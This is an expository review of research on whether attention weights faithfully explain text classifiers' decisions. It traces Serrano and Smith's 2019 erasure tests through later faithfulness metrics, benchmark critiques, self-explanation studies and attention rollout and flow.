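# Sofia Serrano's attention findings and their influence on research into faithful explanation

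## What Serrano and Smith tested in 2019 and what they found

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines many vectors into one by taking a weighted sum. In a model that processes text, there is typically one vector for each word. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the network computes them anew for every text. Because the weights seem to show how much each word counted, researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, often displayed them in the 2010s to explain a model's output. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether the weights really show this. They deleted weights inside trained text classifiers, checked how the output changed, and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

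Sofia Serrano did this work as a doctoral student at the University of Washington, advised by Noah A. Smith, and has been an assistant professor of computer science at Lafayette College since autumn 2024. In a short Lafayette profile, *Sofia Serrano smiles* (2024), Serrano describes a shift in research focus from modelling human thought through language to making large models understandable to people.

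### Attention weights and the vectors behind them

This form of attention comes from machine translation. Earlier neural translators compressed the source sentence, however long, into one vector of fixed size. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector for every source word instead, and had the network form a fresh weighted sum of them for each word of the translation. If hᵢ is the vector at position i and sᵢ is a score that the network computes for it, the weight αᵢ and the resulting vector c are

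αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)  and  c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

The exponential magnifies the differences between scores, so a few positions usually receive most of the weight. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as a grid of grey squares, with English words along one edge and French words along the other, and used the grid to judge which source words mattered more for each translated word.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, extended the idea to document classification. Their network applies attention to the words of each sentence to get a sentence vector, then to the sentences to get a document vector, from which a final layer computes a probability for each class. They coloured restaurant reviews by attention weight, red for sentences and blue for words, and "delicious" and "amazing" had high weights. They interpreted these maps as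 showing which words and sentences contribute to the decision. The maps are appealing because the colours fall roughly where a human reader would put them and the weights require no extra computation.

But attention weighs vectors that an encoder has already computed from the words, not the words themselves. In Yang and colleagues' network, the encoder is a bidirectional recurrent network. It reads the text once in each direction and gives each word a contextualised representation, a vector that also summarises the words on either side. The weight at "delicious" therefore applies to a vector that may contain a good deal of information about the rest of the sentence, but the heat map shows the whole weight on that one word.

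Anyone who reads the heat map as an explanation assumes that a large weight marks a vector that matters to the output, and that the vector stands for its word. Serrano and Smith tested only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors by their importance to the output. They described this as the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet, because it ignores whatever the encoder did to the words beforehand. If the weights misrank the attention layer's immediate inputs, there is little reason to trust them as a ranking of the original words. Jain and Wallace (2019), working independently at the same time, applied a higher standard in *Attention is not Explanation*, testing the weights against the importance of the inputs to the whole model.

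The standard here is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output. An explanation can be faithful even when the output is wrong, such as when a model misclassifies a review.

### The erasure test

The idea of explaining a network by deleting parts of it was not new in 2019. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, had set out erasure as a general method, applicable to single vector dimensions, hidden units or whole words. They also posed the problem of finding the fewest words whose removal changes a model's label. Since trying every combination of words is hopeless for long texts, they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to pick the words, with a reward that shrank as it removed more of them. (They also called attention "an important way to explain the workings of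 neural models", at least for tasks such as translation, where inputs and outputs line up.)

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) is a closer forerunner. Nguyen ranked words by importance with several methods, deleted them in each method's order, and recorded the share of the text that had to be removed before the prediction changed. For a neural classifier of film reviews, that share averaged about 68% when words were deleted at random and about 6% when they were deleted in order of the gradient.

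Serrano and Smith applied this procedure to the attention layer instead of the input words. They ran a text through a trained classifier and kept the vectors and weights at the final attention layer. Then they set the weights of chosen items to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, computed the new weighted sum, and ran the classification layer on it. They did not rerun the encoder, so the remaining vectors still contained any information the encoder had added from the removed items.

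Serrano and Smith renormalised the remaining attention weights, dividing them by their sum, because the document vector would otherwise shrink towards zero. The model had not been trained on vectors shrunk in this way, so a changed output might reflect only the vector's unusual size.

The test compares the output probabilities before and after erasure in two ways. The first is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution departs from the average of the two and takes the mean of those departures. It is zero when the distributions are identical. The second, cruder measure is whether there is a decision flip, meaning that the class with the highest probability has changed.

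Attention can mislead even at this level. Suppose, for example, that a classifier labels a three-sentence restaurant review positive if its total score is above zero and negative otherwise.

| Sentence | Attention weight | Push towards A | Weight × push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Food | 0.3 | +2 | +0.6 |
| Bill | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |

The total is +0.5, so the label is A. The opening sentence has the largest attention weight. Removing it changes the weights on food and bill to 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.8. The label is still A, by a wider margin. Removing only the food sentence instead changes the weights on opening and bill to about 0.71 and 0.29. The total becomes about −0.14, and the label flips to B. Someone following the attention ranking would delete the opening and then the food sentence before reaching B, although deleting the food sentence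 alone is enough. The ranking goes wrong because a weight measures only how much of a vector enters the sum, not what the vector contains.

Gradients supply some of the missing information. The gradient for an attention weight is the rate at which the output changes when that weight changes slightly. In the example, each weight's gradient is proportional to its sentence's push, so removing weights in order of gradient starts with the food sentence and flips the label immediately.

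### Models and data

Serrano and Smith used four datasets. Yahoo Answers contains questions sorted into ten topics. IMDB, Amazon and Yelp contain reviews sorted by rating, with ten classes for IMDB and five each for Amazon and Yelp. Average text length ranged from 73 words for Amazon to 395 for IMDB, and the test sets contained between 13,548 and 650,000 texts.

Serrano and Smith varied the network of Yang and colleagues in two ways. Some models kept the hierarchy and ended in attention over sentences, while "flat" models had a single attention layer over all the words. Each kind had a recurrent encoder that spans the whole sequence, a convolutional encoder that blends a word only with its near neighbours, or no encoder. The main text describes four architectures, but these choices make six, and the appendix gives accuracies for all six on all four datasets, for a total of 24 models, 16 of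 which have an encoder.

### Removing one weight

In their simplest experiment, Serrano and Smith removed the item with the highest attention weight and, separately, another item picked at random. The percentages below are for the hierarchical model with a recurrent encoder, which they treat as their main case.

| Dataset | Only the top item flips the decision | Only the random item does | Each does on its own | Neither does |
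|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Attention does carry information about which items affect the decision. When removing only one of the two items flipped the decision, that item was the one with the highest attention weight far more often than the random one, from roughly three times as often on the Amazon dataset to nine times as often on IMDB. Removing the top item also nearly always produced a larger divergence in the output than removing the random one, and in most of the exceptions the two items had nearly equal weights.

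In 84 to 90% of cases (last column), neither removal changed the decision, although these models usually spread attention over ten sentences or fewer. Even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. Serrano and Smith suggest that redundancy is part of the reason, since a question about sport may signal its topic in several sentences, any one of which would be enough. If so, a model may have used the deleted sentence even when its decision did not change, and single removals cannot establish whether attention reflects importance.

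Later summaries have sometimes exaggerated the result. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write that the 2019 paper found that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused catastrophic failures. Serrano and Smith reported no such failures, and they removed contextualised representations at the attention layer, not tokens from the input.

### Removing many weights

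To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith deleted items cumulatively, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the decision flipped. A good importance ranking should flip it after few deletions. Ideally, they would have compared each ranking with the smallest set of items whose removal flips the decision, but a text of 100 words has more than 10³⁰ subsets, too many to test. They also had no record of which items really mattered. Serrano (2024) explains in the doctoral dissertation *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work* that the encoder may have moved the decisive information into any of the vectors, and nobody knows which.

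Serrano and Smith compared four orders for deleting items: by attention weight, at random, by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight, and by the product of gradient and weight. If another order repeatedly flips the decision with fewer deletions, deleting by attention weight has not given the smallest set of items whose removal flips it. They left out texts with only one item to attend to, and texts whose decision never changed, even when every item was deleted and a vector of zeros replaced the document.

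The attention order often beat the random order but did poorly against the gradient order. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order produced a smaller flipping set than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order produced the smaller set for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

Serrano and Smith tested the claim that the highest attention weights identify what a model's decision rests on. Finding a smaller set of weights whose removal flips the decision counts against that claim, however the set is found. This holds even though gradients may have an advantage in the comparison, since they are computed from the same decision that the removals are meant to flip. Because of that possible advantage, the result does not establish that gradients are good explanations, and Serrano and Smith expressly declined to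 treat them as a gold standard.

Their appendix gives a further reason for caution. In 14 of the 24 models, deleting the item with the highest gradient flipped the decision less often than deleting the item with the highest attention weight. The gradient's overall advantage must therefore come mainly from texts where both orders need several deletions to flip the decision. Deleting the item with the highest product of attention and gradient flipped the decision more often than deleting attention's top item in all 24 models. *Reading Why* (2026), a comparison of three transformers (the architecture behind current language models), still counts how often deleting the top-ranked word changes the answer. For the model with ordinary softmax attention, attention times gradient was again the best ranking other than one made by trying every deletion.

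Changing a model's decision often took a surprisingly large number of deletions, whether words were removed in order of attention weight or in any of the other orders tested. The effect was strongest in flat models with recurrent encoders, which spread attention over hundreds of words. In many cases, deleting the few words with large weights that stand out on a heat map did not change these models' decisions, which flipped only after many words with tiny weights were also deleted. A list of several hundred words would be of little use to a reader as an explanation, even if it were perfectly faithful.

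### What the encoder has to do with it

Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders were copying the decisive signal from a few words into the vectors of many others. The comparison between encoders supports this. In the flat models, decisions flipped after far fewer deletions with convolutional encoders, which let a word mix with at most two neighbours on each side, than with recurrent ones, and after fewer still with no encoder.

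In the models without encoders, attention ranked items about as well as the gradient, or better, though the product of the two was still often more efficient. This is the paper's most favourable result for attention, but these models were between 1.5 and 6.4 percentage points less accurate than their recurrent counterparts. Random deletion also flipped their decisions sooner, which suggests that their decisions were more fragile in general and makes quick flips slightly weaker evidence for any ranking. Still, the pattern bears on the assumption that the main test had set aside. If a recurrent model keeps its decision through many more deletions than a model without context, the information from a given word is evidently no longer confined to that word's vector, so a weight on the vector cannot simply be read as a weight on the word.

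### Counting probability mass instead of items

A fair objection to counting deletions is that it can exaggerate attention's mistakes. The attention and gradient orders might agree on the few large weights and differ only among the hundreds of tiny ones. A person looking at the heat map would regard those tiny weights as tied, but attention would be counted as making many mistakes.

Serrano takes up this complaint in the dissertation and answers it by adding up the original attention weight of everything deleted before the decision flipped. In the restaurant example, the attention order removes 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 of the total, and the gradient order removes 0.3. The two sums would be nearly equal if the orders disagreed only about negligible weights. But in the plots, which were already in the 2019 appendix, the distributions for the gradient and product orders were often about 0.25 or more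 below the one for attention. In a substantial number of texts, then, the better order skipped items with a considerable share of the attention, deleted at least one item with a much smaller weight, and flipped the decision sooner. A reader of the heat map would have seen the difference between those weights. This answers the complaint fairly well, and it is stronger evidence than the item counts alone because it concerns the large weights that people look at.

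### Stated limits

Serrano and Smith were explicit about the experiment's limits. They tested only text classification. With five or ten classes, a flip is hard enough to cause that it is informative, but a translation model or language model has thousands of possible output words, so almost any disturbance might change its output. The flip tests also judge importance by whether the winning class changes. An item with a high attention weight could be influential by pushing towards a class that lost, but the tests would not count this in attention's favour.

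Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer of each model, and only attention that produces a single summary vector. They did not test multi-head attention, in which several sets of weights operate in parallel, or self-attention, in which a layer produces a new vector for every position, both of which transformers use. Serrano's dissertation describes the results of later studies of transformers as "similarly mixed". It also notes that a transformer contains so many attention mechanisms that it is unclear which of them to interpret, a difficulty that the 2019 classifiers did not pose.

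## How faithfulness came to be defined and measured

When Serrano and Smith ran their deletion experiments, researchers had no agreed definition of a faithful explanation. Each group tested for the property it expected a good explanation to have. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an opinion piece without experiments, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to organize these tests by identifying the assumptions behind each one.

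### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and an unfaithful explanation can be very plausible. Suppose engineers attach a second network to a classifier and train it on human-written justifications to produce a sentence defending each decision. The sentences will probably sound sensible, but nothing ensures that they describe what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation gives the model's real reasons. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

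Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Tests should not rely on gold labels (correct answers provided by humans) either, because an explanation method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Nor does an improvement in users' performance show that explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task, although the highlighted items had no bearing on the classifier's decisions. Serrano makes a similar point about training on human feedback, which could make a model's explanations more plausible without making them more faithful.

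The 2019 erasure test follows these rules because it compares a model's output only with the same model's output after a deletion. The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is still in use. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, assesses the methods by both.

### What the tests assume

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the existing tests but endorsed none of them. The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, relied mainly on this assumption. They trained models to imitate an original model's outputs while producing different attention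 weights, and concluded that attention can explain decisions in some cases. Taken literally, the assumption is false, since two programs can sort every list identically using different procedures.

The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's work under this assumption. For each text, Jain and Wallace searched for altered attention weights that left the output almost unchanged. They found such weights and argued that the original weights therefore could not be the explanation.

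Serrano and Smith's work falls under the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Without something like it, a heat map could hardly be faithful. But independence fits the 2019 results badly, because redundant sentences can stand in for one another. Serrano and Smith partly avoided this problem by deleting items cumulatively, and their main negative argument, that a smaller set of items than the one attention picks out can flip the decision, holds however the items interact.

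### Disproof by counterexample

Besides citing the 2019 paper as an example of erasure, Jacovi and Goldberg use it as a warning about models that their designers call "inherently interpretable". Researchers had described attention this way, and Serrano and Smith were among those who gave reason to doubt it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that inherent interpretability should be tested like any other claim. They also list the paper in a trend they call unproductive, in which researchers find cases where an explanation method fails and declare the method unfaithful.

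They argue against this trend on the grounds that every explanation is an approximation. Because it loses information, it must deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and a determined critic will always find them. This reasoning is a little hasty, because a summary can leave out a great deal without getting anything wrong. Serrano and Smith's complaint was that attention often put items in the wrong order, not that it left out detail. Still, the practical point is good, because if every method fails the strict test, the test does not help anyone choose between methods.

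Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted faithfulness to be measured by degree, with a way to judge when a method is faithful enough to use. The degree might vary between models and tasks, so a method might be faithful enough to use for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. It might also vary between inputs, so a user could trust the explanation of one decision but not another.

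The 2019 finding was already largely graded in this sense. Serrano and Smith reported how often attention failed and by how much, on hundreds of thousands of texts, and called it a noisy predictor. They also found that the answer depended on the architecture, with attention doing about as well as the gradient in models without an encoder. Their results even allow some grading by input. When the item with the highest weight mattered less than a random one, the two weights were usually close, so a reader has more reason to trust a large gap. They did not set a threshold for "faithful enough", and neither did Jacovi and Goldberg. Jacovi and Goldberg's description fits the paper's closing words, a binary verdict that attention as an importance ranking "fails to explain model decisions", much better than it fits the results.

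### From a test to a score

Other researchers turned the 2019 procedure into a score for any method that ranks words. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, credit it to Serrano and Smith under the name "Decision Flip - Fraction of Tokens", or DFFOT. Let x be a text of n words, c(x) the class that the model ranks highest, and x₋ₖ the text without the k words that the explanation ranks highest. Then

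DFFOT = the smallest k/n for which c(x₋ₖ) ≠ c(x), or 1 if the class never changes.

Lower is better. If a review of 20 words changes class once the top three words are gone, the score is 3/20 = 0.15.

DFFOT differs from Serrano and Smith's 2019 test in two ways. They left out texts whose decision never changed, whereas DFFOT gives these texts the worst possible score, which penalises the explanation when the model's decision is hard to change. More importantly, DFFOT deletes words from the input, while Serrano and Smith deleted weights on contextualised representations. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, acknowledge this change and explain that they delete the word itself because they take its score to belong to the word. The 2019 test did not rely on this assumption, and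 its comparison of encoders gave reason to doubt it. A bad DFFOT for attention may therefore mean either that the weights misrank the vectors or that the encoder has moved information between them, and the score cannot distinguish the two. However, DFFOT does test what readers usually believe a heat map shows.

Chrysostomou and Aletras reused the 2019 rankings and averaged the results over five encoders and five datasets. With the same additive form of attention as in the 2019 models, deleting the word with the largest attention weight flipped 8.4% of decisions, compared with 8.2% for the largest gradient and 11.7% for the largest product of weight and gradient. The product therefore did best under this kind of deletion too.

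DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer, measured changes in probability instead of flips. (Both Jain and Wallace are among the authors.) If m(x) is the probability that the model gives its chosen class on the whole text, and r is the part that the explanation selects, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

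sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model is 90% sure that a review is positive. If deleting the selected words lowers this to 30%, comprehensiveness is 0.6. If the selected words alone give 85%, sufficiency is 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. This takes a handful of runs of the model, whereas counting how many words must be deleted before the prediction changes may take hundreds.

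The table gives their average comprehensiveness on the five datasets for which they could use BERT, an early transformer. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
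| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E (common sense) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI (inference between sentences) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention does better than random order in every case, though sometimes only slightly, and always does worse than the gradient. This repeats the 2019 result on new tasks and with a different measure. On three of the five datasets, attention agrees more closely than any other method with the passages that people marked, which suggests that it is more plausible than faithful. LIME's lead is somewhat suspect because LIME builds its scores by altering texts, which gives it an advantage on a measure that also alters texts.

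### Testing the metrics

These scores can contradict each other. For the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", Chan and colleagues found that LIME's explanation ranked best of four by DFFOT but worst by sufficiency. To decide which metrics to trust, they paired explanations from established methods with explanations made of random numbers, and counted how often each of six metrics gave the real explanation the better score. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models.

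Comprehensiveness did so in 76.7% of pairs for BERT and 75.5% for a convolutional network. The figures for DFFOT were 67.6% and 64.0%. A cruder metric, which records only whether deleting the top word flips the decision, scored 8.1% and 10.5%. These two decision-flip metrics ranked last over both models combined, although DFFOT scored slightly higher than one correlation-based metric for BERT alone. The cruder metric's scores are so low because usually neither deletion flips the decision, and a tie counts as a failure, so they do not mean that it is worse than tossing a coin.

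Chan and colleagues also explain why DFFOT is noisy. If a model gives an empty text the same class as the full one, its decision will be hard to flip, however good the explanation is. This is a serious fault when the score is used to judge individual explanations. It matters less for the 2019 comparison, because Serrano and Smith tested one deletion order against another on the same text and model, so any such difficulty affected both.

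### Inputs that no model was trained on

A text with half its words missing is unlike anything in a model's training data, so when the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the loss of important words or just the unfamiliar form of what remains. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this can distort ERASER's scores. They trained a detector to distinguish whole texts, highlighted fragments, and the text left after deleting those fragments, then combined it with an ordinary classifier. The combined model gave the classifier's usual output on whole texts, zero confidence in the original class on the leftover text, and complete confidence in that class on the highlighted fragments.

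On film reviews, this raised attention's comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's accuracy score of 92.4 or the highlighted words. Random highlighting rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without manipulation. This is a problem even if no published scores were manipulated, because the scores depend on how a model behaves on inputs that its users never submit, and that behaviour can change completely without affecting anything they see.

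Hase and colleagues had raised the issue earlier, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). According to Hsia and colleagues, the paper proposed adding randomly masked copies of every text to the training data, so that texts with gaps are not new to the model when it is tested on them.

Serrano and Smith had anticipated part of this criticism when they renormalised the remaining weights, which kept the document vector a weighted average of vectors that the encoder had produced for that text. But the average can still be atypical, since after hundreds of deletions it consists entirely of vectors to which the model had given almost no weight. Among the 2019 findings, the criticism therefore applies most to the very late flips in the flat models and least to the deletions of a single weight.

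In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a faithful explanation. Its scores must predict the effects of interventions to within a set tolerance ("agreement"), and the model's training must have covered the altered states that those interventions create ("validity"). They work at Guide Labs, a company whose language model is trained to fill in masked words, so its training includes inputs with missing words throughout. By their standard, the 2019 classifiers could have no faithful explanation of this kind, because they were not trained with items removed. That seems too strong. The lack of such training makes an explanation harder to check but does not make it false, so validity is better understood as a requirement on the test than on the explanation.

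### Sentences with a known answer

In the 2024 dissertation, Serrano used sentences for which we know which items really matter, information the 2019 test lacked. In "These teenagers who aren't revealing Tina are concurring", for example, a model that chooses "are" over "is" for valid reasons must have used "These", "teenagers" or "aren't", so a good explanation should rank at least one of them near the top. These labels conflict less with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against gold labels than it may seem, because they mark what a correct answer requires rather than what a reader would find convincing. However, they don't help when the model answers wrongly.

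Serrano compared two methods of ranking tokens (words or pieces of words) on three language models with 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo. Both methods start from the gradient of the output with respect to each token's input vector. One adds up the absolute values of the gradient's components, and the other multiplies the gradient by the input vector. Each method's score is the average share of the preceding tokens that one must go through, from the top of the ranking, to reach the first piece of evidence.

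The sentence about Tina comes from BLiMP, a collection of sentences for testing grammar, with deliberately odd content. Because the oddity might distort the results, Serrano repeated the test on more natural sentences that each model had generated. A last set tested knowledge of fiction instead of grammar. In it, the model names a book's main character, and the evidence is the book's title.

| Sentences | Model | Gradient size | Gradient × vector | Random |
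|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd, grammar | Llama 2 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Odd, grammar | Mistral | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Odd, grammar | OLMo | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Natural, grammar | Llama 2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Natural, grammar | Mistral | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Natural, grammar | OLMo | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Fiction | Llama 2 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Fiction | Mistral | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
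| Fiction | OLMo | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

On grammar, the choice of method did not depend on whether the sentences were odd. Gradient size was the better method for Llama 2 and Mistral with both kinds of sentences, and for OLMo neither method was convincingly better than random order. This is only mildly reassuring about unnatural inputs, because whether the other method seemed to work at all for Llama 2 did depend on the sentences. It went from useless with one kind to nearly as good as gradient size with the other.

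The recommendation did not hold for the fiction sentences. Gradient size did worse than random order for all three models, and the other method did at best about as well as random. The fiction sentences were longer, but when Serrano split them by length, the recommendation did not hold in either half. Serrano concludes that a test should use the same kind of evidence that the explanations will later have to find. The tests also differed in what the methods explained. In the grammar tests, they explained why the model preferred one verb form to another, while in the fiction tests they explained the model's prediction of a name without comparing it to an alternative. This difference may account for some of the reversal, and Mistral's fiction set seems to have had only 38 sentences. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that a method found faithful on one task will be faithful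 on another.

### Explanations in a model's own words

Current language models can also explain an answer in ordinary sentences, which do not rank words and so give an erasure test nothing to delete. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a different criterion: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. They give a second model a question and the first model's answer, and ask it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly altered question. It makes one prediction without the first model's explanation and one with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the score is

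normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For example, an improvement from 80% to 85% closes a quarter of the gap to perfect prediction, so it scores 0.25. Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for this sort of graded measure. It also avoids unnatural inputs, because the altered questions are real records from the same datasets that differ from the originals in at most two features, such as a patient's age.

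Across 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, explanations closed 11 to 37% of the gap. But for 5 to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

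An explanation can help predict a model's behavior without describing how the model reached its answer. Serrano had already raised this doubt about earlier tests of this kind. When there are few possible answers, a single relevant keyword may be enough to guess the right one, even if the rest of the explanation is misleading. All of Mayne and colleagues' main tasks have two possible answers. To check whether a model's own explanation is better than an outsider's, they substituted explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on scores of 30 to 36%. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but explanations from models with no access to the computation they were explaining still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

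## Tracing attention back to the input words: rollout and flow

Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer in each model. A transformer has attention in every layer, and each layer computes a new vector for every word as a weighted sum of the vectors from the layer below. After a few layers, a word's vector may contain information from every word in the sentence, so a large attention weight on that vector is poor evidence that the word itself mattered. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout and attention flow, two ways of tracing attention from any layer back to the input words using only the attention weights.

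They illustrated the problem with a small transformer trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". In the first few layers the attention weights varied from word to word, but above the third layer they were almost uniform, even when the model answered correctly.

Abnar and Zuidema describe this as consistent with Serrano and Smith, who they say showed that attention weights need not correspond to the relative importance of input tokens. That is not quite accurate, because the 2019 experiment compared the weights only with the importance of the contextualised representations. The difference matters because tracing the weights back to the input, as rollout and flow do, fixes only one of two possible problems. It is enough if the weights rank the vectors correctly but the vectors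 no longer stand for single words. If the weights misrank the vectors, rollout and flow will pass the mistake down to the words, because they accept every layer's weights.

### The two algorithms

A transformer layer adds the output of attention to the vector that was already at each position. This shortcut, the residual connection, keeps a good deal of each word in its own place. Let W be a layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads (the parallel sets of weights), where row i holds the weights that position i gives to every position. To account for the shortcut, Abnar and Zuidema use

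A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix, in which every position attends only to itself. Each row still sums to 1.

Rollout treats each entry of A as the proportion of information that passes along one connection. The proportion that travels along a path through the layers is the product of the entries on that path, and the total from one word is the sum over all paths that start at that word. Multiplying the matrices, from the top layer down to the first, computes this sum.

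Flow treats the entries as the capacities of pipes. For each input word, an algorithm computes the maximum flow between that word and a chosen position in the top layer without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and paths that share a pipe must share its capacity.

Take a text of two words and a model with two layers:

W₁ = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]], so A₁ = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]]

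W₂ = [[0.1, 0.9], [0.5, 0.5]], so A₂ = [[0.55, 0.45], [0.25, 0.75]]

In the top layer, position 1 gives word 2 a raw weight of 0.9. Rollout from the same position gives

word 1: 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.585

word 2: 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.415

Flow takes the smaller number on each path instead of the product:

word 1: min(0.55, 0.9) + min(0.45, 0.2) = 0.75

word 2: min(0.55, 0.1) + min(0.45, 0.8) = 0.55

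The two words' flow scores add up to 1.3 because the algorithm solves a separate flow problem for each word and can use the same connection in both.

Both methods rank word 1 first, while the raw weights put word 2 far ahead. This reversal depends on the residual term, because multiplying W₂ by W₁ without it gives 0.44 for word 1 and 0.56 for word 2. The ranking therefore depends on the value of 0.5, which Abnar and Zuidema assumed rather than measured.

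Flow is also much slower than rollout. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens rather than the square, so doubling the length of a text makes flow take about 16 times as long.

### The first tests

To estimate how much each word mattered, Abnar and Zuidema replaced the words one at a time with a placeholder for unknown words and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. This resembles an erasure test, except that the placeholder still fills the word's position. They then computed the rank correlation between these scores and attention from the position that feeds the classifier. They also compared attention with gradients, using models including DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT) trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The table gives results for the final layer.

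| Method | Verb number, word replacement | Verb number, gradients | Sentiment, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 ± 0.39 | 0.46 ± 0.35 | 0.09 ± 0.21 |
| Rollout | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.54 ± 0.31 | 0.13 ± 0.20 |
| Flow | 0.70 ± 0.22 | 0.61 ± 0.28 | 0.14 ± 0.21 |

The first column shows a large improvement, and with 2,000 sentences it can't be chance. The spreads, which appear to be standard deviations across sentences, are still wide, so raw attention must have ranked the words in roughly the wrong order for many sentences. An average of 0.71 for rollout is also of little use to someone who wants to explain one particular decision. Raw attention in the first layer, where the vectors still represent single words, reached 0.69 without any tracing, so on this model rollout mostly recovered what the first layer already showed.

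The sentiment correlations are very low for all three methods, as Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge. They come from only 100 sentences, and the gap between 0.09 and 0.14 is less than twice its standard error if the two averages are treated as independent. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that they tested only encoders, in which every word can attend to every other. In a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, words attend only to earlier ones, so both methods would favour the start of the text unless the weights were corrected for this.

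### Adding what the weights leave out

A transformer converts each vector into a value vector before summing them, and a large weight on a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing to the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured ‖αf(x)‖, the length of the transformed vector f(x) after multiplying it by its weight α. This measure addresses the 2019 finding more directly than rollout does, because it accounts for some of what the weight multiplies.

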